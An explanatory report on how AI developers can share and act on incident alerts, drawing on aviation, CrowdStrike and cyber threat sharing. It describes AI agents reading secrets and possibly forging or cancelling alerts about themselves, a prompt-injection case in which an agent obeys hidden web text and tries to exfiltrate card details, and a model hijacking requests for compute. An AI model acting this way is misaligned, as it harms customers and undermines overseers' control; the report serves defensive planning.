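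The hub does have to keep its contact list and a recent backup of it. CodeRED's vendor rebuilt its service from a backup dated 31 March 2025, more than seven months before the attackers encrypted its files. Infosecurity Magazine notes that some user accounts were missing as a result. If an AI channel were restored from a backup that old, any member that had joined since then would drop off the list and might not realise it.

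### Forged alerts and how to detect them

In November 2021, hackers used an FBI email system to send thousands of false warnings of a cyberattack, according to DW's *Hackers break into FBI email server* (2021). They exploited a configuration mistake in a web portal that the FBI used to communicate with state and local police. The FBI said in a statement quoted by MeriTalk that the server pushed notifications to the portal's users. So the attackers had taken over something very like an alert hub.

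The messages told recipients that an intruder was in their systems. According to TechCentral.ie's *FBI e-mail server hacked to send fake cyber attack alerts* (2021), they came from an official FBI address, and the headers that show an email's origin also appeared legitimate. A careful recipient who checked both would have been more convinced that the warning was real.

Recipients can check an alert more reliably if the sender adds a *digital signature*. The sender has a secret key, a long number that it never shares, and publishes a matching public key. Its software combines the secret key with the text of the alert to produce the signature. A recipient's software uses the public key to confirm that the signature was made with the secret key and that nobody has changed the text since. An attacker who controls the hub can't produce a valid signature without the sender's secret key.

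Signatures help only if the sender creates them on a machine separate from the hub. If the FBI's server had automatically signed everything it sent, the forged warnings would have had valid signatures too. Each alert also needs a date and a number inside the signed text, or an attacker could record a genuine alert and send it again months later.

In an AI incident, the misbehaving system may be able to reach the key used to sign alerts. In July, OpenAI's agents were able to read the company's stored secrets. An agent that found a signing key among such secrets could send alerts in its developer's name or cancel a real alert about itself. Developers could keep the key in a small hardware device that signs only when a person presses a button. Even then, the signature would prove only who sent the alert, and an engineer could still sign a mistaken alert in good faith.

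A recipient that doubts an alert can call the sender to confirm it, but only on a number it already had, because a number given in a forged alert would reach the forger.

### Why discussion exercises are not enough

Members need to practice all of this. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, wrote a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents after running two tabletop exercises, in which about 150 AI specialists talked through imaginary events. More than 50 of them attended the first exercise, at a Microsoft office in Virginia. According to SecurityWeek, one of its aims was to find opportunities to share information about incidents.

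Talking through an incident can reveal that two companies each expected the other to warn a contractor. But to find outdated telephone numbers or spam filters that block its messages, the hub has to send a real message without notice, sometimes at three in the morning on a Sunday, and count how many members have a person confirm it within an hour. Some drills should also switch off the hub to test the backup, and others should include an alert with an invalid signature to see who acts on it.

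Hawaii's false missile alert began as a drill, so a test message needs a label that nobody can misread. The software could also block test messages from being forwarded to anyone outside the exercise.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

A channel can also do harm when it delivers a message perfectly. CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, looks for signs of attack on customers' computers. On 19 July 2024 the company sent Falcon new instructions for spotting a technique that attackers might use, and Windows computers that received them crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27.

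TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that about 8.5 million Windows devices crashed. That is an average of more than 100,000 a minute. They made up less than 1% of all Windows devices but included computers at hospitals and airlines. Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but did little for those already stuck in a loop of crashing and restarting. People had to repair many of those by hand. CrowdStrike took until 29 July to get about 99% of its Windows software back online.

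The fault was a small mismatch, described in CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The definition for this type of instruction listed 21 inputs, but the program that read the instructions supplied only 20. For over four months this caused no problem, because every instruction accepted any value for the 21st input and the program never read it. One of the new instructions on 19 July required a specific value. The program tried to read the missing input, went past the end of its list and crashed. Because it ran in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed too.

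Several checks had missed the mismatch because none of them tested whether the program supplied the 21st input. The company's 12 automated test cases all accepted any value for that input, as had the four earlier instructions sent to customers. The tool that approved each update was designed on the assumption that the program would supply all 21.

Before the outage, CrowdStrike was already releasing new versions of its software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Urgent instructions about new threats skipped those stages because they had to arrive quickly. After the outage, CrowdStrike began sending these in stages too, and let customers choose when and where to install them. If the July update had gone first to 1% of the affected computers, and CrowdStrike had stopped it when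 they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

An alert that only people read can't crash software. Having software read the labelled fields in each alert would save recipients time, but a missing or unexpected value could then crash the same program at every company on the channel. That program should set aside any alert it can't read and show it to a person. Its makers should also test every field with realistic values, because CrowdStrike's tests didn't do this.

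If an alert includes instructions that machines follow automatically, such as blocking a model, the risk is much closer to CrowdStrike's. The text of the alert can go to everyone at once while the instructions go to a few machines first. This delays protection for most machines, perhaps by an hour, but limits the damage from a bad instruction.

### Copies of a model that the developer can't reach

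Someone who downloads an *open-weight* model, one whose developer has published the weights, may retrain it, rename it and pass it on. The developer then can't tell who is running it, and the person using a copy may not know which model it came from. That person wouldn't realize that an alert naming the original could apply to their copy.

The developer can't see what goes wrong with these copies either. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that incident reporting should therefore cover the whole chain of organisations that supply and deploy a model. They write that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents. Half of the downloaded agents were meant to operate in unconstrained environments, and most of those could do things like browse the web or control a computer.

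Companies along that chain could pass on an alert. The site that hosts a model could put a warning on the model's page and email people who had downloaded it using an account. The software that runs models on a user's own computer could check a public list of warnings each time it starts, and could recognise an unmodified copy by its contents even if somebody had renamed it. Neither method would reach a copy on an offline computer, and the software's check would miss a retrained copy because retraining changes the contents.

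Even a user who receives the warning may not be able to do much. Each user of a downloaded model has to install any repair, and some never will. Staged disclosure also works less well for these models because there is no date after which most copies are safe. Publishing the details of a flaw helps attackers for as long as people keep running the old version.

Some people who run open-weight models are attackers. Matias and Zhang describe work from June 2026 in which University of Toronto researchers showed that freely available models could power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it copied itself from one device to another. An alert to the model's users would not stop such a worm. The alert needs to reach the people whose devices the worm might attack, and most of them have no connection with the model.

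### Relying on other members to keep watch

Members of a channel may monitor their own systems less because they expect others to warn them. The earlier example, in which a flaw exposes five developers and each has a 30% chance of noticing it, shows why. Monitoring raises a lone developer's chance of learning about the flaw from zero to 30%. If the other four already monitor and share what they find, the developer has a 76% chance without monitoring, and its own monitoring raises that only to 83%. Monitoring takes as much effort as before, but for shared flaws it now brings about a quarter of the benefit.

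If all five reason this way, detection falls for everyone:

| Each developer's chance of noticing | Chance that at least one of five notices |
|---|---|
| 30% | 83% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 7% | 30% |

Carelessness would have to cut each developer's chance of catching a shared flaw to about 7% before the channel left them no better off than a single developer monitoring properly by itself. So for shared flaws, some complacency would weaken the channel without making it useless.

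Local incidents, which happen only on one developer's network, are different because no other member can see them. If the developer's chance of noticing one falls from 30% to 10%, it misses about 90% of them instead of 70%, and the channel can't make up for the loss. The victims would also wait longer to hear. A household can't easily let its own detection weaken this way, because every linked alarm contains a working sensor whether or not the owner relies on the others.

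Members would become more complacent if they took silence on the channel as evidence of safety. GovAI concludes that current reporting rules don't reliably ensure that companies report incidents, so the absence of reports is weak evidence of how many there were. The same would be true of the channel, because incidents can go unnoticed, as break-ins did in Irregular's tests.

The channel's rules could require each member to keep monitoring its own systems, but members could easily claim to comply without monitoring well. A better check is for a developer to plant harmless imitations of known incidents in its own records, without telling the staff who monitor those records, and count how many the staff find. If they find only three in ten, a month without alerts gives the developer little reassurance.

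## What recipients should do when an alert arrives

A household has only one response to a smoke alarm, which is to leave. People can rehearse it, and a false alarm usually means only a few minutes outside. A company that receives an AI alert has to choose among several responses, ranging from an hour or so of an engineer's time to switching off a service that customers depend on.

### Five responses, from a log search to a pause

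The table lists the main responses, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Response | Developer | Deployer | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search logs for the same pattern | Searches the inputs and outputs of models it hosts | Searches what its own agents did | Some privacy |
| Raise monitoring | Checks more outputs and holds back suspicious ones | Has staff approve risky actions | Some speed |
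| Withdraw a tool or permission | Switches off a tool it hosts, such as a web browser, for every customer | Takes the tool or password away from its own agents | Any task that needs the tool |
| Return to an earlier model | Moves every customer back | Chooses the earlier version, if the developer still offers it | Newer abilities, and any product that relies on them |
| Pause the deployment | Stops running the model for customers | Switches off its own agents | The whole service |

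Most of these measures come from *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), which proposed ways for developers to restrict a model already in use. The paper also suggested narrower measures, such as blocking particular users or limiting requests per hour. In one of its hypothetical cases, a developer learns that people are using its model to destabilise a small country's government. The developer brings back an hourly limit for everyone except approved customers whose work affects safety, such as emergency services.

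An earlier model is not always safe, because it may have the same flaw. O'Brien and colleagues allow for withdrawing older versions too when nobody knows whether reverting to them would help.

The losses from a pause grow as more products depend on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it. In some industries today, a sudden shutdown could lead to deaths. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers and safety-critical customers to agree in advance on a fallback, which could be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Contracts should also let the developer restrict the model in an emergency. Otherwise, the developer could end up restarting a dangerous model to keep a promise of uninterrupted service.

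### When a response is worth its cost

A recipient should act when the probability that the alert is real exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would avert. If the probability is *p*, the cost *C* and the loss *L*, acting pays on average when p × L is more than C, which is the same as:

p > C ÷ L

Suppose a real incident counts as a loss of 50 points for the recipient, a log search as 1, withdrawing a tool as 10 and a pause as 20. The last two columns use the precision of the example channel described earlier, first when one sender was enough and then when two had to agree.

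| Response | Cost | Threshold | Worth it at 9%? | Worth it at 36%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search logs | 1 | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| Withdraw a tool | 10 | 20% | No | Yes |
| Pause | 20 | 40% | No | No |

Under the one-sender rule, each company would receive about ten alerts a year, and on average slightly less than one would be real. A company that paused after every alert would lose about 200 points a year to the pauses and avert a loss of about 43. A company that searched after every alert would lose about 10 points a year to the searches.

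A search doesn't stop an attack, so it helps only if the recipient acts on the result. Suppose a search finds the pattern at 90% of affected companies, and also at 5% of unaffected ones because some harmless traffic looks similar. A company that puts its chance of being affected at 9% before searching should raise that estimate to 64% if it finds the pattern, which is enough to justify a pause. If it finds nothing, it should lower the estimate to about 1%.

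Anthropic followed this sequence in July. OpenAI's warning alone would hardly have justified stopping all of Anthropic's hacking tests, but the three incidents the search uncovered did. Anthropic later found a fourth, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026).

A company that runs the same model should monitor more closely for a while even if its search finds nothing, because it could still encounter the same trick later.

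One easy way to misapply the rule is to assume that every real incident affects the recipient. In the example channel, a real incident exposed only five of the 20 developers. A recipient that didn't know whether it was one of the five would have to lower its estimate from 9% to about 2%, which barely justifies a search. When an alert names the model and tool, the recipient can resolve much of this doubt within a minute, but only if it keeps an up-to-date list of what it runs.

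The thresholds are also based on comparing each response with doing nothing. If withdrawing a tool would avert 30 of the 50 points and a pause would avert all 50, the pause averts 20 more points, but its downside is 10 points larger. The company should then be at least 50% sure before choosing the pause over withdrawing the tool.

Finally, the disruption from pausing depends on what the recipient is running. Pausing a hacking test that has no customers may be little more disruptive than a log search, so even a weak alert could justify it. AISI could reasonably have postponed its July tests on such an alert. An incident may also harm outsiders. If they would lose another 150 points, the total loss is 200 and the threshold for a pause drops from 40% to 10%, so a company that counts only its own losses will wait too long.

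### Which responses can be automatic

O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for gentle responses and a high one for shutdown. They would automate responses when people would be too slow, and have people handle those that need careful thought. Their example of a fast failure is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault.

A developer can automate more within its own fleet than in response to another company's alert, because it can examine the original evidence and knows that every copy of the model has the flaw. Its estimate may therefore pass 20% before anyone has looked at the case, which would justify automatically taking a tool away from the agents involved. It should extend the change to the rest of the fleet in stages, to avoid a failure like CrowdStrike's.

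When an alert comes from another company, software can safely check that it is genuine, compare it with the list of models in use, start the log search and increase monitoring, because little would be wasted if the alert were false. A person should normally decide on anything that customers would notice. If alerts could automatically pause other companies' services, anyone who forged one convincingly could shut down several competitors' services with a single message.

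On the numbers alone, withdrawing a tool is the better choice at 36%, but an engineer who spends ten minutes on the evidence may decide otherwise. Ten minutes could be too long for agents that move money or control machinery. Software could hold those agents' risky actions immediately and release them after half an hour unless a person extends the hold.

The person on duty also needs the authority to act. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' invented cases, a model takes over other users' requests overnight to get itself more computing power. When more than 3% of answers are unsatisfactory, software automatically cuts off all but essential users. By 5 a.m. the security team works out that something has hijacked the requests. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team's leader follows a written plan and shuts the model down. O'Brien and colleagues compare this shared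 authority to the cord that any worker on Toyota's production line can pull to stop the line.

US officials have since moved in this direction. After intrusions in government and critical infrastructure, CISA called on 3 December for tighter access controls and authorisation in advance (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

### The US practices of October 2026

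On 16 October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA released ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and test AI agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) uses "super intelligence", the government's current term for advanced AI, and groups the practices into five stages:

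| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitors |
| Respond | Collect, keep and analyse evidence; limit and shut down the activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; inform the public |

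Preparation matters most to a company waiting for someone else's alert. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a written policy that matches defined scenarios with responses, and systems that can enforce it automatically. They also recommend a quick way to block or terminate agents, severity scores for incidents and near misses, regular drills, and a channel for outsiders to report problems. A developer with all of this could act on an alert within minutes. OpenAI might have handled Hugging Face's disclosure differently if its plan had included the scenario "someone reports an attack by an unknown AI agent".

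Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, adds that the agencies want companies to have "shut down policies" for taking a model or test offline. They also want executives to be briefed on the risks and more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. Waiting for an executive could delay a pause at night. A company could avoid this by letting the engineer on duty stop a test and requiring an executive's approval only to restart it.

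The agencies also warn against relying only on AI systems to restrain other AI systems. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that developers had come to do almost exactly that, because their tests produce too much data for people to read.

The practices fit the July incidents better than they fit alerts in general. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that break the operator's limits. They count text planted by an attacker as an instruction, so the invented booking agent, which obeyed hidden text on a hotel's page, would not have caused a control incident, even though other companies would urgently need to know about it. The three reporting practices also don't list competitors as a separate group to notify. A developer could follow them and warn its victims,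 the government and the public without directly alerting another developer with the same flaw.

### Why a duty to report doesn't create a response

The Frontier Model Forum warned a NIST workshop in May against assuming that "reporting mandates substitute for response capability". A law can require a developer to send an alert by a deadline, but the engineer who receives it still needs searchable records and permission to act.

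A CISA exercise in 2026 showed how differently recipients can respond to alerts. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes how the agency's testers attacked a government services body and a water company at the same time, using the same methods. Staff at one of them caught the first malicious program and disconnected the affected machines in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At the other, thousands of false alarms buried the real ones and nobody responded. The testers read that organisation's security team's email to see whether anyone had noticed.

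Both organisations had monitoring that raised alerts, so more alerts would not have helped the one that ignored them. The other responded quickly, but the testers took over its Windows network too. Members of an AI channel could likewise respond within minutes and still fail to contain an incident, if they remove one agent but miss the password it has already copied.

Saul (2026), who runs Amazon Web Services' incident response team for customers, advises companies to list the accounts and keys that each AI system uses and to draw up a decision tree before an incident happens. The tree should show what the company can isolate without breaking its service and what it would lose by doing nothing. These roughly correspond to *C* and *L* in the rule above.

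Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that an operator that can't tell how far an incident has spread may suspend a whole system unnecessarily. Deployers can also choose designs that are easier to restrict. For example, if an agent's browser can be switched off separately, its owner has a less disruptive option than a full pause. In May, CISA (2026) and agencies in four other countries advised organisations adopting AI agents to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" (quoted by TinyFish).

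### Pausing together

A developer that pauses alone may lose customers to competitors that carry on. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers pause together. Each would test its models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its research and development and notify the others, which would pause related work too. They would all study the problem, add safeguards and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

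Alaga and Schuett described four ways to get developers to pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to do so, or accept the verdict of one auditor that tests everyone's models. Governments could also require the tests and pauses by law. They identified antitrust law as the main legal obstacle.

Their trigger was a failed test, whereas most of the alerts discussed here would follow something that had already happened. Under the decision rule, a joint pause suits only serious dangers. If all 20 developers in the example paused, they would lose 400 points in total. If a real incident exposed five of them, those five would lose 250 points in total, so the pause would lose more than it saved even if the alert were certainly real. If outsiders would lose another 150 points for each exposed developer, the total loss from the incident would rise to 1,000,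 and the pause would be worthwhile if the probability that the alert was real were above 40%.

O'Brien and colleagues suggested reducing the loss from pausing through a pool modelled on the clubs in which shipowners insure one another. Developers would pay into the pool, which would cover part of a member's losses if it had to withdraw a model. If the pool covered half of the 20 points, the member's own threshold for a pause would fall from 40% to 20%. The pool would need strict payout rules, since members might otherwise use it to cover ordinary commercial failures.

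Since 2023, developers have put some of these ideas into their own policies, but fewer into agreements with one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that several developers have published safety frameworks with differing commitments. Some include deleting a dangerous model's weights, while others go no further than pausing development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one framework for promising to pause "when necessary" and to withdraw a model as a last resort without specifying what would trigger either step. Such a promise would give little help to an engineer deciding how to respond to an alert.

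Some proposals go further than governments are willing to go. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide, but concedes that there was not enough political will for a halt. *Who Can Say No?* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2026 that the industry must slow its improvement of the most advanced capabilities. He was calling for a slower pace in general, not a pause that starts when an alert arrives. There is no public sign that developers agreed to stop together after the July incidents.

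All these plans assume the developer can still stop its model. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, consider cases where human oversight no longer constrains an AI system. The developer might then need help from the cloud company whose computers run the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that cloud companies and developers prepare a joint plan, since the cloud company could cut off a model even if nobody knew who was running it.

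### One alert from receipt to all-clear

The hypothetical alert from the travel company about its booking agent shows how the steps work together. A bank uses the same model, Larch 2, in agents that help customers dispute card payments. These agents read shops' and hotels' web pages to check what the customer bought.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 14:20 | The travel company sends its alert about hidden text on a hotel's web page |
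| 14:21 | The bank's software verifies the signature, finds Larch 2 with a browser on its list, starts a log search and pages the engineer on duty |
| 14:50 | The search shows that on Monday an agent tried to send card details to the address in the alert, and that a filter blocked the message |
| 14:55 | The engineer takes the browser away from all the bank's Larch 2 agents, and staff start checking web pages by hand |
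| 15:20 | The bank sends its own alert, naming a second web page with the hidden text |
| 17:00 | Larch's developer reproduces the attack and finds that the earlier model, Larch 1, also obeys the text |
| 20:00 | The travel company sends its promised update, which now lists six pages |
| Wednesday, 11:00 | The developer adds a filter that removes hidden text before the model reads a page |
| 16:00 | The bank tests the filter on copies of all six pages and gives the browser back to 5% of its agents |
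| Friday, 10:00 | The bank gives the browser back to the rest, and the travel company sends an all-clear under the original alert's number |

At 14:21 the bank knows only that a genuine member has sent an alert about a model it runs. Even a 9% probability justifies a search. By 14:50 the bank has found the attacker's address in its own records, next to a customer's card details. It can now be nearly certain, which meets the thresholds for both withdrawing the browser and pausing the agents. The engineer chooses to withdraw the browser because the agents can't obey hidden text on pages they can't open. A pause would add little protection and would stop the agents from answering customers' questions about existing disputes.

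The developer considers returning every customer to Larch 1, but its test shows that this would remove newer abilities without fixing the flaw. The developer instead asks deployers to switch off browsing wherever they can until the filter is ready. It leaves the choice to them because some, such as a news search service, can do almost nothing without browsing.

The bank tests the filter itself rather than relying on the developer's word that it works, and restores a few agents first in case the attacker has changed the text. For a model that had shown it could cause a catastrophe, O'Brien and colleagues would set a much stricter standard, which would involve outside testers and might mean never restoring the model.

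Friday's all-clear lists what the filter blocks and which pages the companies tested. It doesn't order recipients to restore anything, because a recipient with an older version of the browser tool may not have the filter yet.

The law firm, which also runs Larch 2, received the same alert and found nothing in its logs. It kept its browser, blocked the attacker's address and had staff approve every outgoing message until Friday. For almost three days, its lawyers waited longer for their agents' work, although none of those agents had opened any of the six pages.

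## What alert sharing has achieved in aviation and cybersecurity

Competitors in aviation and cybersecurity have shared warnings for decades, but in very different ways. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 safety reports from pilots and other aviation workers and issued 36 alerts. The US government's automated system for cyber threats shared more than 10 million warnings in 2024, when it had about a third as many participants as in 2020.

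### Confidential reports to NASA

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain. Everyone on board died. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines. AISI was in a similar position to the TWA crew in July 2026, when it began testing a model that Anthropic already knew had attacked real systems.

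The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, wanted to collect such reports and share them quickly. It recognised that its power to punish people would discourage them from reporting, so it asked NASA to run the system, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

Anyone can send a report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up details. NASA then returns the part of the form that bears the reporter's name, removes other identifying information and destroys the original. The FAA is not allowed to ask NASA who was involved, nor is NASA allowed to disclose this to the FAA.

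Reporters also get limited immunity. Someone who breaks a rule by accident and files a report within 10 days normally avoids a fine or a suspended licence, although the FAA can still find that they committed a violation. The immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

Gabriel Accascina, the pilot who criticised SAFE on CircleID, once used the system after flying without clearance through a corner of the controlled airspace around a major airport. Another radio call had drowned out the words that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". The mistake had no consequences, but another pilot could make it in more dangerous circumstances.

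A reader of that article pointed out in a comment that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft without anyone reporting it. This makes the immunity more valuable, because a pilot who stays silent may be caught anyway. An AI developer that stays silent about what its agents did is less likely to be caught, because often nobody else is watching.

### What NASA's alerts have changed

When a report describes a continuing hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid or a confusing procedure, ASRS analysts alert an organisation that can fix it, though NASA can't order anyone to act. They send an Alert Bulletin for urgent hazards and a For Your Information notice for less urgent ones. They raise some of these hazards again in a monthly teleconference with the FAA.

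NASA gives three examples of responses from 2023:

- Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X, so that pilots would not mistake a closed area of pavement for one in use.
- The FAA found that two charts disagreed about the direction in which aircraft should circle while waiting near a navigation beacon, and set a date for correcting them.
- Charlotte airport traced a report of wrong taxiing instructions to a controller's mistake and worked with its controllers on giving correct ones.

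These repairs are modest, and most were only promised. But each alert reached somebody who could check the problem and act on it. NASA also credits ASRS with contributing to larger changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical parts of a flight, and the development of systems that warn pilots of an impending collision.

Nobody has measured how many accidents the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has prevented, and NASA calls the number unknowable. Flying became much safer over the system's 50 years for many other reasons, including better aircraft and training. The number of reports doesn't show how common a hazard is either, because reporting is voluntary.

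The staff have also struggled to keep up with the number of reports, which has grown from about 400 a month in the early days to more than 10,000 in a typical month now. When Linda Connell directed the system, InvestigateWest reported that about 10 part-time experts reviewed every report but could fully process only 20% of them. Connell said funding had been flat since 1997.

Screening ASRS reports can take five working days, so the system is mainly a way of learning from mistakes. Aviation has faster channels for urgent dangers. The FAA publishes notices to pilots about temporary hazards such as closed runways, and can issue emergency orders to airlines. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day, the FAA ordered airlines to ground about 171 similar aircraft until they had inspected them.

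That order worked much more like an interlinked smoke alarm, because a fault in one aircraft led to action on all the others within a day. But it depended on a regulator that knew who operated the aircraft and had the legal power to ground them. No shared channel among AI developers would have that power, and nobody has a list of who runs downloaded models.

Some other industries also separate learning from enforcement, as aviation does. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares reporting in nine US industries and finds that one system rarely serves both purposes well. People won't volunteer their mistakes to an office that may fine them for it. The FAA has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes, for groups such as pilots, dispatchers and technicians.

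### What SAFE copies from aviation

The AI industry modelled its incident exchange, SAFE, on ASRS. SAFE copies several of ASRS's important features, but not the two that do most to protect the person reporting.

| | ASRS | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individuals | Member organisations |
| Is reporting voluntary? | Yes | Joining is, but members must report |
| Who receives reports | NASA, which neither regulates nor competes with reporters | An exchange set up by the industry |
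| Near misses | Yes | Some |
| Identity | NASA removes names and returns them | A promise to remove names, with no working procedure yet |
| Protection from penalties | Limited immunity | None |
| Lessons | Public database and newsletter | Recommendations, published where appropriate |

The FAA can offer immunity to people who report incidents because it can waive its own fines. SAFE would find this hard to copy because it has no power over the regulators and courts that a developer fears. Anonymity would also protect developers less than it protects pilots. Airline and air taxi pilots filed 4,695 reports in February 2026, so a single report is hard to trace to its pilot. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so readers could often guess which one had reported an incident.

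SAFE also expects its members to publish some reports, whereas a pilot who reports to NASA never has to go public. Accascina proposes keeping individual reports confidential and making the lessons public by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions. The company involved could correct errors but would not decide alone whether publication was safe.

ASRS, the model for SAFE, relies on what people write on a form and say on the telephone. SAFE could improve on this because its reports would come with the agent's own records. The Linux Foundation says SAFE could also turn its findings into reusable tests and detection rules, so that a recipient could check for a flaw by running a program.

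### Centres for each industry

In cybersecurity, much of the sharing goes through information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs. Companies in an industry send their centre what they have seen, such as an attacker's methods or a newly discovered flaw. Analysts combine these reports with other sources, pick out what matters most to the industry and send it to members. Members also talk to each other directly in committees and interest groups. A national council connects the centres, so a warning from banking can reach hospitals.

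*Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, a statement from the technology industry's information sharing and analysis centre (IT-ISAC), says that people used to regard such centres as ineffective, but their instinct now is to create one whenever somebody notices a gap. This shows that the model is popular, but a count of the attacks it has stopped would be stronger evidence that it works.

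IT-ISAC opposes the government's plan for a separate AI centre. It argues that AI is only one of many tools attackers use, and that existing centres already share warnings about it. IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, but the argument is reasonable for attacks by people who use AI. It is weaker for an incident in which a model attacks someone without being told to. The organisations running the model most need that warning, and they may belong to a dozen industries.

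### Ten million automatic warnings

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA started in 2016, comes closest to linking organisations the way wires link smoke alarms. A participant's software sends a record of a threat, such as a malicious web address, in a standard format called STIX. CISA's software checks the record for personal information, refers any it finds to a human reviewer and hides the sender's identity. It then passes the record to the other participants in real time, and their software can use it to block the threat. Participation is free and voluntary.

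The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG) audits the system every two years. The figures below come from the 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*.

| Year | Participants | Warnings shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
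| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The volume of shared warnings fell by more than 90% in 2022, mainly because one federal agency, which had been contributing about 9 million warnings, stopped sharing. SC Media's *Federal threat sharing system revival promised by CISA* attributes the agency's departure to security concerns.

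The recovery in 2024 also depended on a single participant, a cybersecurity platform that joined that March. It supplied 89% of the warnings in the public collection and 83% of those in the collection for federal agencies. The annual total adds these collections together, so it probably counts most of the platform's warnings twice. Without the platform's warnings, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million, a much smaller improvement on 2023.

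Even in the best years, the number of warnings shared was a poor measure of their usefulness. Auditors interviewed eight participants for DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing* (2022), which covered 2019 and 2020, and the participants generally said that most warnings lacked enough context to act on. A record might list an internet address without explaining why it was dangerous or whether it still was. Some warnings flagged harmless addresses, and recipients who blocked those could cut off legitimate traffic. The auditors could not confirm how many warnings CISA had shared, because CISA's records were incomplete and contradictory.

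The audit cited a shortage of staff as one cause. It also found that smaller agencies and companies could describe a threat in an email but lacked the people and tools to put that description into the required format.

CISA released a new version of AIS in March 2022 that scores each warning, so recipients can filter out those they consider unreliable. In the later audit, the private participants who gave feedback called AIS useful, but only 10 of the 135 participants the auditors approached responded. None of the 25 federal agencies they approached replied.

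AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. Neither audit counted the attacks AIS had prevented. CISA agreed to evaluate the costs and benefits by June 2026.

### Do shared cyber warnings stop attacks?

Researchers have measured some of what the audits left out by studying other networks. The most direct evidence comes from *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, a 2026 paper by Galloway, Alrawi and colleagues. In their experiment, they put traceable network addresses into program files, submitted the files to security companies and followed the addresses from one company to the next. Once companies shared the information, somebody almost always disrupted the threat, but a few companies acted as bottlenecks and delayed sharing by hours to days.

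A delay like that can make a warning worthless. *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) examined about six million records from ten public sources and cites research showing that 54% of malware samples are active for only 24 hours. Malicious web addresses usually arrived in time, with 72% appearing no later than on VirusTotal, a popular scanning service, but signatures that identify malware were much slower. Only 0.09% of the indicators contained a rule that software could use to detect an attack, so most recipients had to work out for themselves what to look for.

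Checking warnings before passing them on has its own drawback. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) examines a coalition of more than 4,000 volunteers who collected web domains that criminals were using during the COVID-19 pandemic. The coalition automatically checked submissions against VirusTotal before adding them to its blocklist. This kept false alarms low but also rejected many of the domains that members had found themselves. At most 3.6% of the resulting list was related to COVID-19.

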